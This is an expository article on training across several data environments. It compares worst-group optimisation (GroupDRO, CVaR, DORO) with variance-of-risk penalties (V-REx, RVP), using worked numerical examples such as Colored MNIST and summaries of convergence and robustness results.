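# Worst-group training and variance-of-risk penalties: two ways to learn from several environments

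## What problem do the two objectives try to solve?

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) are two methods of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources. Both aim to produce a model that still works when conditions differ from those under which the training data were gathered. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data. GroupDRO instead minimises the error on the source where the model performs worst, while V-REx minimises the average error plus a penalty on how much the error varies between sources.

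An *environment* is a source or condition under which somebody collected part of the data: one hospital, say, or one camera. Each environment e has its own distribution over inputs X and labels Y. A predictor f turns an input into a guess at the label, and a loss function ℓ scores how bad the guess is. The *risk* of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from environment e.

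With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is just the error rate.

A *group* is any labelled subset of the data over which one measures risk. It can be an environment or a subset defined some other way. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) sort bird photographs into four groups, one for each pairing of bird (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model could get all 56 wrong and still classify about 99% of the training images correctly.

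The standard procedure, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples, regardless of which environment they came from. ERM is sound if future examples come from the same distribution as the training pool, but it does not protect against high loss on a small group or in an environment that was not in the pool.

### Why average training picks up the background

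The usual illustration of the problem comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows the output of a commercial image-labelling service on three photographs. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

Three photographs are weak evidence, but the same paper also reports a larger experiment. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, and tested it at those ten places and nine others. It misidentified 19% of the animals at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both, so it probably does not explain the gap. The background does not fully explain it either, because when the researchers cropped each picture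 to the animal, the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new places (20%) as at the familiar ones (8%).

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes how ERM can learn to classify animals by their background. If most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, the rule "green means cow, beige means camel" has a low training error, so minimizing the average loss does not rule it out. Background is a *spurious feature* here because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments.

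A model trained with ERM may rely on a spurious feature for two reasons. The feature may be the better predictor on the pooled training data, in which case ERM is working as intended. Or it may only be easier to learn. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a toy case in which one feature determines the label perfectly in every environment and a second matches the label most of the time. A network trained with ERM may still rely on the second feature if that feature is easier to use.

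Pooling data from different environments loses information. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in the pictures from one country and 90% in the pictures from another. Someone who merges the two sets sees only a strong correlation between cows and grass, but comparing them shows that the correlation varies, which is a reason to distrust it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that common practice discards this evidence. For example, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits derives from an older collection whose writers worked under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike.

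An *invariant predictor* relies only on relations between features and label that are the same in every environment. In the cow example, it would use the animal's shape.

### One goal, two objectives

What one would like to minimise is the risk in the worst environment the model may ever meet:

R_OOD(f) = the maximum of R_e(f) over all possible environments e.

("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) Nobody can compute this maximum, because the set of possible environments includes ones that nobody has seen. Zhao notes that no predictor can do well if the set contains environments with arbitrary labels, but that a set that is too narrow may leave out the change that matters in use. Any method therefore has to assume something about how future environments relate to the observed ones, and the two objectives rest on different assumptions.

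Let R_1, …, R_m be a predictor's risks in the m training environments, and let R̄ be their mean. Then:

- GroupDRO minimises max(R_1, …, R_m).
- V-REx minimises R̄ + λ · (1/m) Σ (R_e − R̄)².

The second term of V-REx is the variance of the m risks, weighted by λ ≥ 0. When λ = 0, only the mean remains, which is ERM if the environments are of equal size. As λ grows, making the risks equal comes to matter more than making them low. Krueger and colleagues (2020), who introduced V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use the sum of the risks instead of the mean, so their coefficient β equals mλ. Both objectives work with neural networks. For GroupDRO, Sagawa and colleagues provide an algorithm that shifts weight towards high-loss groups during training.

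Now consider what a test might look like. In the milder case the test data are a new mixture of known groups: the same hospitals, but with more patients from the small one. If a share q_e of the test examples comes from group e, the test risk is Σ q_e R_e, a weighted average of the training risks. An average cannot exceed its largest member. So the quantity that GroupDRO minimises is an upper bound on the risk under every such mixture, and the bound is tight, since the mixture might consist of the worst group alone. (This holds for the true risks. Estimates from a small group can be far off.)

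The harsher case is an environment more extreme than any in training. Suppose cows stood on grass 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but stand on grass only 10% of the time at test time. No mixture of the two training sets gives 10%, and the largest training risk does not bound the risk in the new environment. Krueger and colleagues assume that the differences between training environments show the direction in which future ones will differ, though the change may be much larger. An environment further out along the same line then corresponds to a weighted sum of the training environments in which the weights add up to one but some are negative. If all the training risks equal r, the weighted sum is also r whatever the weights, so the risk stays the same in the more extreme environment.

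That argument covers only changes along directions in which the training environments vary. If every training picture came from a summer pasture, equal risks are no evidence of how well the model will perform on pictures taken in snow.

### Colored MNIST, worked by hand

The standard test case for this disagreement is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits. The construction has four steps.

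1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Draw a colour code by copying the final label and flipping it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second, 0.9 in the test environment.
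4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit, which corresponds to the cow, therefore predicts the final label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour, which corresponds to the grass, predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time at test, where the correlation is reversed.

Take two idealised predictors. One reads only the colour. The other reads only the shape, and recognises every digit perfectly. Their error rates follow directly from the flipping probabilities:

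| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Training maximum | Training mean | Training variance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Shape alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

ERM selects the colour predictor because its mean risk is lower, 0.15 against 0.25 for shape. GroupDRO also selects colour, because its maximum risk is lower, 0.20 against 0.25. A worst-case criterion gives no protection here because colour predicts better than shape even in the training environment where colour does worst. Shape is better only on variance. Under V-REx, the colour predictor scores 0.15 + 0.0025λ and the shape predictor 0.25, so V-REx selects shape once λ exceeds 40.

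Equality alone would not be enough, since a coin toss has an error of 0.50 in every environment and a variance of zero. The mean term is what separates shape from the coin. A model may also use both features at once, but for error rates this changes nothing in training: where colour and shape disagree, colour is the more reliable of the two in both training environments, so the best combined rule is to follow colour. (Networks train on a smoother loss, for which the combination does help a little.)

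If future data come only from mixtures of the two training environments, colour never errs more than 20% of the time, and using shape instead lowers accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points with no benefit. The table is therefore not a plain defeat for GroupDRO. The test environment lies outside these mixtures, because getting its flipping probability of 0.9 from 0.2 and 0.1 requires weights of 8 and −7 (8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9). Applying the same weights to the training errors gives the test errors, which are 0.90 for colour and 8 × 0.25 − 7 × 0.25 = 0.25 for shape. Colored MNIST thus exactly matches the assumption of Krueger and colleagues that the test environment differs from the training environments in the same way they differ from each other, but by much more. This exact match makes it a clear illustration of the idea but weak evidence that real environments behave this way.

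### Where the two ideas came from

Worst-case optimisation is the older idea. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newsvendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which chooses the decision that does best under the worst parameter value in a given set. The subject was long neglected until Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and others revived it in the late 1990s. In 2013 Ben-Tal and co-authors turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data. Sagawa and colleagues found that such sets are likely to include implausible worst cases. They adopted a narrower setting from Hu and colleagues (2018) and Oren and colleagues (2019), which guards only against mixtures of known groups, and applied it to large neural networks.

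In statistics, *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014) had already proposed choosing regression coefficients to maximise the explained variance in the worst group. In one of its examples, the outcome is X₁ + ηX₂ plus noise, where the inputs are independent standard normals and η varies evenly between −4 and 6 across the data. Least squares on the pooled data gives both variables a coefficient of 1. Its explained variance is 2η, which averages 2 but falls to −8 when η is −4, far worse than predicting a constant. The maximin fit drops X₂ and has an explained variance of 1 for every η. A worst-case criterion can therefore find the stable feature, but it does so here because the effect of X₂ changes sign within the training data. In the training environments of Colored MNIST, the effect of colour varies only in strength.

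The other line of work begins with causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same under interventions on the other variables. Their method tests sets of variables, keeps each set whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, and reports the variables common to all the sets it keeps. Arjovsky and colleagues objected that the computation this search requires grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the method assumes variables with a causal meaning, which pixels do not have. Their 2019 proposal, invariant risk minimization (IRM), trains a network to represent its input so that the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

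Risk extrapolation followed in 2020 and imposed an even looser requirement. Its variance-penalty version, V-REx, matches only the risk, a single number per environment, whereas Peters and colleagues match whole distributions of errors and IRM matches optimal classifiers. This makes V-REx easy to add to any network. However, risks can differ because the model relies on a spurious feature or because some environments have noisier labels, and the penalty cannot distinguish these two causes. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

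## How does training on the worst group work?

Sagawa and colleagues write the GroupDRO objective as a minimum over models of a maximum over mixtures of groups:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g R_g(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, R_g(θ) is its risk on group g, and q = (q_1, …, q_m) is a list of nonnegative weights that add up to one. Each q describes one mixture of the groups. The inner maximum is the model's risk on its worst mixture, and the outer minimization finds the parameters that make this risk as low as possible.

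For a fixed model, the weighted average of the group risks reaches its maximum when all the weight is on the group with the highest risk, since a weighted average cannot exceed the largest risk. If two groups tie for the highest risk, any split of the weight between them gives the same value.

The formula keeps the mixtures because groups can tie for the highest risk. For example, a model might predict the same number θ for every example and be trained with squared loss. In group A the label is always 0, so R_A = θ². In group B the labels average 1 and have a variance of 0.2, so R_B = (1 − θ)² + 0.2. At θ = 0.5 the risks are 0.25 and 0.45. Raising θ lowers B's risk and raises A's until both equal 0.36 at θ = 0.6, and no other θ has a lower maximum risk. But neither group's gradient is zero there. A step on A lowers θ and a step on B raises it, so a procedure that trains only on the currently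 worst group jumps back and forth around the solution. With weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, the two gradients cancel exactly.

An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues (2019) picked the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts the group weights gradually.

### The algorithm

The algorithm stores the current parameters and the current group weights, which normally start at 1/m each. It then repeats four steps:

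1. Pick one of the m groups at random, all with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, with a second step size η_θ multiplied by the group's new weight.

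Because the first step ignores group size, the algorithm draws from the 56 waterbirds on land as often as from the largest group. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples and add momentum to the parameter updates. The running time is within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because most of it is spent computing the loss and its gradient.

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so a group's weight depends on the sum of all the losses drawn from it so far, and one odd example changes little if the step size is small. No weight ever reaches zero, so a group the model has already learned can regain influence if its loss rises again. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out that this kind of update is the Hedge algorithm of Freund and Schapire (1997),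 a general method for spreading weight over options whose payoffs become known round by round.

Suppose four groups have risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the weights start out equal, and η_q = 1. To keep the luck of the draw out of the example, let all four weights change at once, using each group's risk in place of a single loss:

| Group | Risk | Old weight | exp(risk) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
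| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.33 |

In the next parameter step, the fourth group's gradient has a weight of a third instead of a quarter. If the risks never changed, ten such updates would put 93% of the weight on the fourth group. In training, however, the parameter steps do more to lower the fourth group's risk as its weight grows, and its share stops growing once another group's risk is as high.

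In the sampled version, the weights change more abruptly. If the sampled example comes from the fourth group and has a loss of 0.6, that group's weight rises to 0.38 and the others fall to 0.21. If it comes from the first group and has a loss of 0.1, the first group's weight also rises, to 0.27, even though that group has the lowest loss. Over many draws, every group comes up about equally often, so these increases roughly cancel and the weights depend on the differences in loss.

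### How fast it converges

Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee for convex losses. A loss is convex in the parameters if, between any two parameter settings, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses and neural networks do not. The guarantee concerns the average of all the parameter settings visited in T steps. The worst-group risk of this average exceeds the lowest achievable worst-group risk, in expectation, by at most

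2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T),

where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. The error thus shrinks as one over the square root of T, and halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The factor m in front increases the number of examples needed. Zhang and colleagues explain that each step sees only one of the m groups, so its loss has to be multiplied by m to represent all the groups without bias, which makes the steps very noisy. Getting within ε of the best worst-group risk then takes on the order of m² log m / ε² examples. By that formula, going from 10 groups to 100 multiplies the number of examples by 200.

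Later algorithms are faster. Zhang and colleagues need on the order of m log m / ε² examples, so going from 10 groups to 100 multiplies the number of examples by 20. One of their methods draws an example from every group at each step. Another draws a single example, from a group picked with probability equal to its current weight. Soma and colleagues (2022) had shown that no method can get below the order of m / ε² when every example is a fresh draw, so further improvement is limited to a factor of about log m. With a fixed training set, an algorithm can reuse examples. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for this setting that needs computation of order m √(n̄ log m) / ε, where n̄ is the average number of examples per group. Because this grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², it is faster than the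 methods above when ε is small, which for 10 groups of 1,000 examples means below roughly 0.05, ignoring constants. All these results assume convex risks, so the evidence for GroupDRO on neural networks comes from experiments.

### Could fixed weights do the same job?

In the example with groups A and B, minimising 0.4 R_A + 0.6 R_B gives θ = 0.6, which is also the GroupDRO solution. Anyone who already knew these two weights could have reached it by ordinary training on reweighted data, which is called *importance weighting*.

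Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights always exist if the losses are continuous and convex and the permitted parameters form a closed, bounded, convex set. Under these conditions, swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the value, so there is a pair (θ*, q*) in which q* is a worst mixture for θ* and θ* is a best model for q*. The GroupDRO model is therefore a solution of training with the fixed weights q*, though other models may do equally well on that mixture.

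This has limited practical use because the weights depend on the solution. Finding the weights 0.4 and 0.6 requires solving the GroupDRO problem first. The usual rule of thumb is to weight each group by the inverse of its size. If A and B are equally large, this gives them equal weights, so θ = 0.5 and the worst risk is 0.45, compared with 0.36 for GroupDRO. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, on a language task, upweighting the small groups gave slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ERM.

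If the loss is not convex, there may be no weights for which minimizing the weighted loss gives the GroupDRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a single parameter between 0 and 1. The GroupDRO solution θ* has a worst loss of 0.6, but for any weights on the two points, the weighted loss is lowest at one of two other parameter values, θ₁ or θ₂, where the worst loss is 1.0.

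Some illustrative numbers show how this can happen:

| Parameter | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At θ* the weighted loss is 0.6 for any weights. At θ₁ it equals the weight on point 2, and at θ₂ it equals the weight on point 1. At least one of these weights is always 0.5 or less, so θ₁ or θ₂ always has a lower weighted loss than θ*. This table could not occur with convex losses, because the setting halfway between θ₁ and θ₂ would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, and θ* would not be the best worst-case choice.

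Some fixed weights may still make the weighted gradient zero at θ*, but that does not make θ* a minimum of the weighted loss, and ordinary training with those weights can end up somewhere else. So for neural networks, GroupDRO is not equivalent to reweighting, and even well-chosen weights may not reproduce the solution it finds.

### Capping the weights

The maximum loss across groups can depend entirely on one unusual group. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with 16 groups whose outcomes are zeros and ones, using squared loss and a model that is again a single number. In the first group, half the outcomes are ones. In the other 15, the share of ones ranges from 86% to 100%. GroupDRO yields 0.5, the best guess for the first group, although a slightly higher number would barely raise that group's loss and would clearly lower the loss in the other 15.

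One remedy is to limit how much weight a single group can receive. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) over groups, at level α, is the worst case over all mixtures in which no weight exceeds 1/(αm):

CVaR_α = max over q of Σ q_g R_g, with 0 ≤ q_g ≤ 1/(αm) and Σ q_g = 1.

The maximum is easy to find. Give the worst group as much weight as the cap allows, then the next worst, and continue until the weights add up to one. If αm is a whole number k, the result is the average of the k highest risks. For the four risks used earlier:

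| Level α | Cap on each weight | Weights on risks 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.30 (the mean) |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.45 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 (the maximum) |

As the cap loosens, CVaR moves from the mean to the maximum. Going beyond the maximum requires negative weights. In the example with 16 groups, averaging the five highest risks moves the solution from 0.5 to 0.8. The first group's risk rises by 0.09, while the average risk of the other fifteen falls by 0.168. This is clearly better if the first group is a faulty data source, but if it is a hospital with unusual patients, the cap removes some of the protection that worst-case methods are meant to provide.

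### When nobody has labelled the groups

GroupDRO needs a group label for each training example. Often nobody has recorded these labels, or nobody knows in advance which groups will matter. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) addresses services such as speech recognition, where the provider seldom knows its users' demographics. It also describes a feedback loop in which users whom the system serves badly tend to leave. The next training set then contains fewer people like them, and the retrained model may serve those who remain in that group even worse.

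When group labels are missing, one can apply the worst case to individual examples instead. CVaR over examples is the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. It equals the highest possible weighted average loss when no example out of n has a weight above 1/(αn).

The CVaR is an upper bound on the risk of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. A group with share p ≥ α has pn members, and its risk is the weighted average loss with weight 1/(pn) on each member and zero on everyone else. The CVaR is the largest weighted average loss when no weight exceeds 1/(αn). Since 1/(pn) is at most 1/(αn), the group's risk cannot exceed the CVaR. This holds however the group is defined, so the bound also covers groups that nobody has thought of.

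Hashimoto and colleagues used a related objective, in which the example weights must stay within a set distance of equal weights, measured by the chi-squared divergence. Like CVaR, this objective ignores all losses below a threshold, but it squares the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds the threshold. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that it gives a looser bound than CVaR for the same minimum group size.

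To test the method, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English using autocomplete systems. They then used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. The method raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 under ERM to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the majority. The systems were simple models that predict each word from the one before, and the long-run effects come from the simulation, so the results are better evidence that the method can help than of how much it would help today.

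The tightness of the bound depends on how losses vary within groups. If every example in a group has the same loss, the worst fraction of examples can coincide with the worst group, and the bound is exact. But suppose α is 0.1 and a classifier gets 10% of the examples wrong, spread evenly over all groups. With a loss of 1 per error, the worst tenth of the data consists entirely of errors, so CVaR is 1, while every group's risk is only 0.1. CVaR is also 1 for a classifier that gets every example in one small group wrong and the other 90% of the data right.

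With this loss, CVaR equals the overall error rate divided by α, capped at 1, so below the cap minimising CVaR is the same as minimising average error. Training normally uses smoother losses, for which the two objectives differ. Even with these losses, the worst examples may be the hard cases of a group that is doing well on average, and training then focuses on a group that did not need it.

### Outliers

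A mislabeled example has a high loss when the model predicts the correct label, and CVaR over examples then gives it the maximum weight. If 5% of the examples are mislabeled and α is 10%, they can take up half of the total weight, compared with 5% in ERM. GroupDRO is somewhat less sensitive to mislabeled examples because it averages the losses within each group before comparing groups, and one wrong label in a group of 1,000 has little effect on the average.

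Zhai and colleagues tested the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, CVaR and the chi-squared objective had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Both methods became stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 examples on which models trained with ERM had the highest losses. Zhai (2025) returns to the experiment in the thesis *Contextures* and reports that both methods also outperformed ERM after the removal.

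Removing a fifth of the data because it is hard to fit may remove more than outliers, so this result alone is ambiguous. A follow-up experiment gave clearer evidence. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced data, ERM performed only slightly worse, while the other two methods again became inaccurate and unstable.

As a remedy, Zhai and colleagues propose DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization). At each step it discards the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses as possible outliers, then computes CVaR or the chi-squared objective on the rest. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy was 64.6% with ERM, 63.9% with CVaR and 68.0% with DORO using CVaR, though the 95% intervals overlap. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the figures were 53.9%, 66.4% and 72.2%. On COMPAS all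 three methods were within one percentage point of each other.

Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and none of the strategies they tried for choosing without those labels was satisfactory. The method therefore needs no group labels for training but still needs them for model selection, and much of its benefit could disappear without them.

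Trimming can also discard the people whom the method is meant to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues had already observed that a set of corrupted examples with high losses can look just like a minority group. In CelebA the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and the best trimming fraction in one series of runs was 0.5%, enough in principle to discard more than half of that group. The theoretical guarantee is weak for groups this small. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's risk is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. With α = 0.008 and ε = 0.005, the second quantity is about 27σ, which is looser than the limit of σ/√α, or about 11σ, that follows from the group's size whatever the training method.

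Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) that objectives like CVaR may be the wrong starting point when the training data contain outliers, since they can amplify the damage. They treat corruption of the training data and change at test time as separate problems, and measure the test-time change by how far the data points move instead of by how much weight each one receives. If an adversary can replace a fraction ε of the training examples, their algorithm still gets within order √ε of the best worst-case loss. The guarantee holds for models built on a weighted sum of the inputs, with convex losses that grow no faster than linearly, so it does not extend to neural networks.

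## How is a variance penalty related to the worst case?

A training step has the same form under GroupDRO and V-REx, although GroupDRO takes the maximum of the environments' risks and V-REx adds a penalty on their variance. Each step multiplies every environment's gradient by a weight and moves the parameters against the weighted sum. GroupDRO shifts weight towards the environments with the highest risk, while V-REx's weights come from differentiating its objective.

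The gradient of the mean risk R̄ is the average of the m gradients ∇R_e. The gradient of the variance is (2/m) Σ (R_e − R̄)(∇R_e − ∇R̄). Because the deviations R_e − R̄ add up to zero, the part containing ∇R̄ drops out. Multiplying what remains by λ and adding the gradient of the mean gives Σ w_e ∇R_e, with

w_e = (1/m)(1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄)).

These weights add up to one for every λ. For the four risks used in the previous section, whose mean is 0.3, they are:

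| Objective | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.2 | Risk 0.3 | Risk 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx, λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| V-REx, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| V-REx, λ = 2.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| V-REx, λ = 5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| GroupDRO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A negative weight means that training pushes up the risk of the easiest environment, though that risk may still fall if the changes that help the harder environments also help this one. An environment's weight turns negative when its risk is more than 1/(2λ) below the mean. The first environment is 0.2 below the mean, so its weight changes sign at λ = 2.5. Up to that point, a V-REx step is the same as a step on some ordinary mixture of the four environments. Qiao and Low (2024) show in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that a strong penalty can also reverse the gradient in invariant risk minimization,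 and they note that V-REx has a similar property.

Past that point, making the predictor worse can improve its score. At λ = 5, the score for the four risks is 0.3 + 5 × 0.035 = 0.475. If the lowest risk rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the others stay the same, the score falls to 0.470. This cannot happen with GroupDRO, because raising one risk never lowers the maximum.

Krueger and colleagues defend this behaviour in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. In their runs on Colored MNIST, a penalty coefficient β of 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training environments, so that solution is the best of these by GroupDRO's criterion. Larger penalties raised the training risks but also made performance more even across environments with other colour correlations, including reversed ones.

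### One formula, several sets of weights

GroupDRO and CVaR are both the maximum of a weighted sum of risks,

max over q in Q of Σ q_e R_e,

and differ only in Q, the set of allowed weights. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, treat all the versions in which Q is a convex part of the simplex and contains the equal weights. (The simplex is the set of all nonnegative weights that add up to one.) Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, allow negative weights as well, which brings in two relatives of V-REx. One is their own Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the risks to their mean. The other is minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced alongside V-REx.

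Two of the sets limit how far the weights may stray from equality. The measure is the chi-squared divergence from equal weights,

D(q) = (1/m) Σ (m q_e − 1)²,

which is 0 for equal weights and m − 1 when a single environment has all the weight. The weights with D(q) ≤ r form a ball of radius r around the equal weights. In every row below, the weights must add up to one, and the last column gives the maximum for the risks 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

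| Allowed weights | Resulting objective | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1/m each | ERM with equally weighted environments | 0.30 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in any order | A ranked average | 0.38 |
| From 0 to 1/(αm), with α = 1/2 | CVaR | 0.45 |
| Nonnegative, D(q) ≤ r, with r = 2 | About the mean plus √r standard deviations | 0.556 |
| Any sign, D(q) ≤ r, with r = 2 | Exactly the mean plus √r standard deviations (RVP) | 0.565 |
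| Nonnegative | GroupDRO | 0.60 |
| At least λ_min, with λ_min = −0.25 | MM-REx | 0.90 |

Enlarging Q can raise the maximum but never lower it, so choosing Q means choosing how bad a mixture to prepare for. The ranked average, from Soma and colleagues, gives the largest weight to the highest risk, the next largest to the second highest, and so on. If these weights fall off steeply enough, training minimises the highest risk first and uses the second highest to choose between models whose highest risks are nearly equal. GroupDRO's objective, by contrast, depends only on the highest risk.

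### Where the standard deviation comes from

The two chi-squared rows follow from a short calculation. Any weighted sum of the risks equals their mean plus a correction:

Σ q_e R_e = R̄ + Σ (q_e − 1/m)(R_e − R̄).

The correction is largest when the weights deviate from 1/m in proportion to how the risks deviate from R̄. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot exceed the length of the first list of deviations times the length of the second. The first length is at most √(r/m), by the limit on D(q), and the second is √m · s, where s is the standard deviation of the risks. The maximum is therefore R̄ + √r · s, and the weights that reach it are

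q_e = (1/m)(1 + √r (R_e − R̄)/s).

For the four risks, s is about 0.187. With r = 2, the best weights are −0.13, 0.06, 0.25 and 0.82, and the maximum is 0.3 + 1.414 × 0.187 = 0.565. The first weight is negative, so this solution lies outside the simplex. If the weights must be nonnegative, the best choice is 0, 0, 0.15 and 0.85, which gives 0.556. The two versions agree for smaller balls, because the best weights are nonnegative even without the constraint as long as √r is at most s divided by the gap between the mean and the lowest risk, which here means r ≤ 0.875.

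Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, prove the version with nonnegative weights for the losses of individual training examples. If reaching the mean plus √r standard deviations would require a negative weight, the worst case falls short of that value by at most r times the range of the losses. (They halve the divergence, so their formula has 2ρ where other versions have ρ.) The shortfall is usually zero with thousands of examples and a small radius, but with four environments and a radius large enough to matter, reaching that value often requires negative weights.

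The link between distance and standard deviation also holds for measures other than chi-squared. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, and Kuhn and colleagues show that for any smooth divergence of the same general type, suitably scaled, the worst case is the mean plus √r standard deviations, up to an error that shrinks faster than √r. This is because all these measures are close to the same quadratic function near equal weights.

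If the weights are nonnegative and every risk is convex in the parameters, then every mixture of the risks is convex, and so is the maximum over mixtures. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation may not be convex. Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which the loss is |θ − X| and X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The loss is convex in θ, but its standard deviation has several local minima. A method that allows negative weights therefore loses the convergence guarantees for convex losses, which do not apply to neural networks in either case.

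### How to read the coefficient of RVP

The RVP objective is R̄ + κs, where κ = √r. Xie and colleagues suggest choosing κ statistically, much as Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong had chosen r for individual examples. With n examples and r = 2.71/n, the minimised worst case is a 95% upper confidence bound on the lowest achievable risk when n is large. To adapt the idea to environments, Xie and colleagues assume that the m training environments are a random sample from some population of environments. They set κ = 1.96/√m, so that the RVP objective exceeds the population's average risk with a probability of about 97.5%.

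For three environments this gives κ = 1.13. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which gives a poor approximation with a sample of three. If the risks are normally distributed across environments, the exact bound requires κ of about 3.0. The guarantee also covers only the average risk across the population of environments, so it does not bound the risk in an unusually hard one.

Xie and colleagues tested κ = 1.13 on PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles, training on three styles and recording the lowest accuracy over all four. RVP's lowest accuracy was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than ERM's, depending on the style left out, and standard deviations across repeated runs were 0.6 to 2.4 points. These are the best accuracies reached at any point in training, so they overstate how well every method performs. The experiment shows that the rule gives a usable coefficient,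 but the results are too noisy to show that the coefficient is a good one.

### Going beyond the maximum

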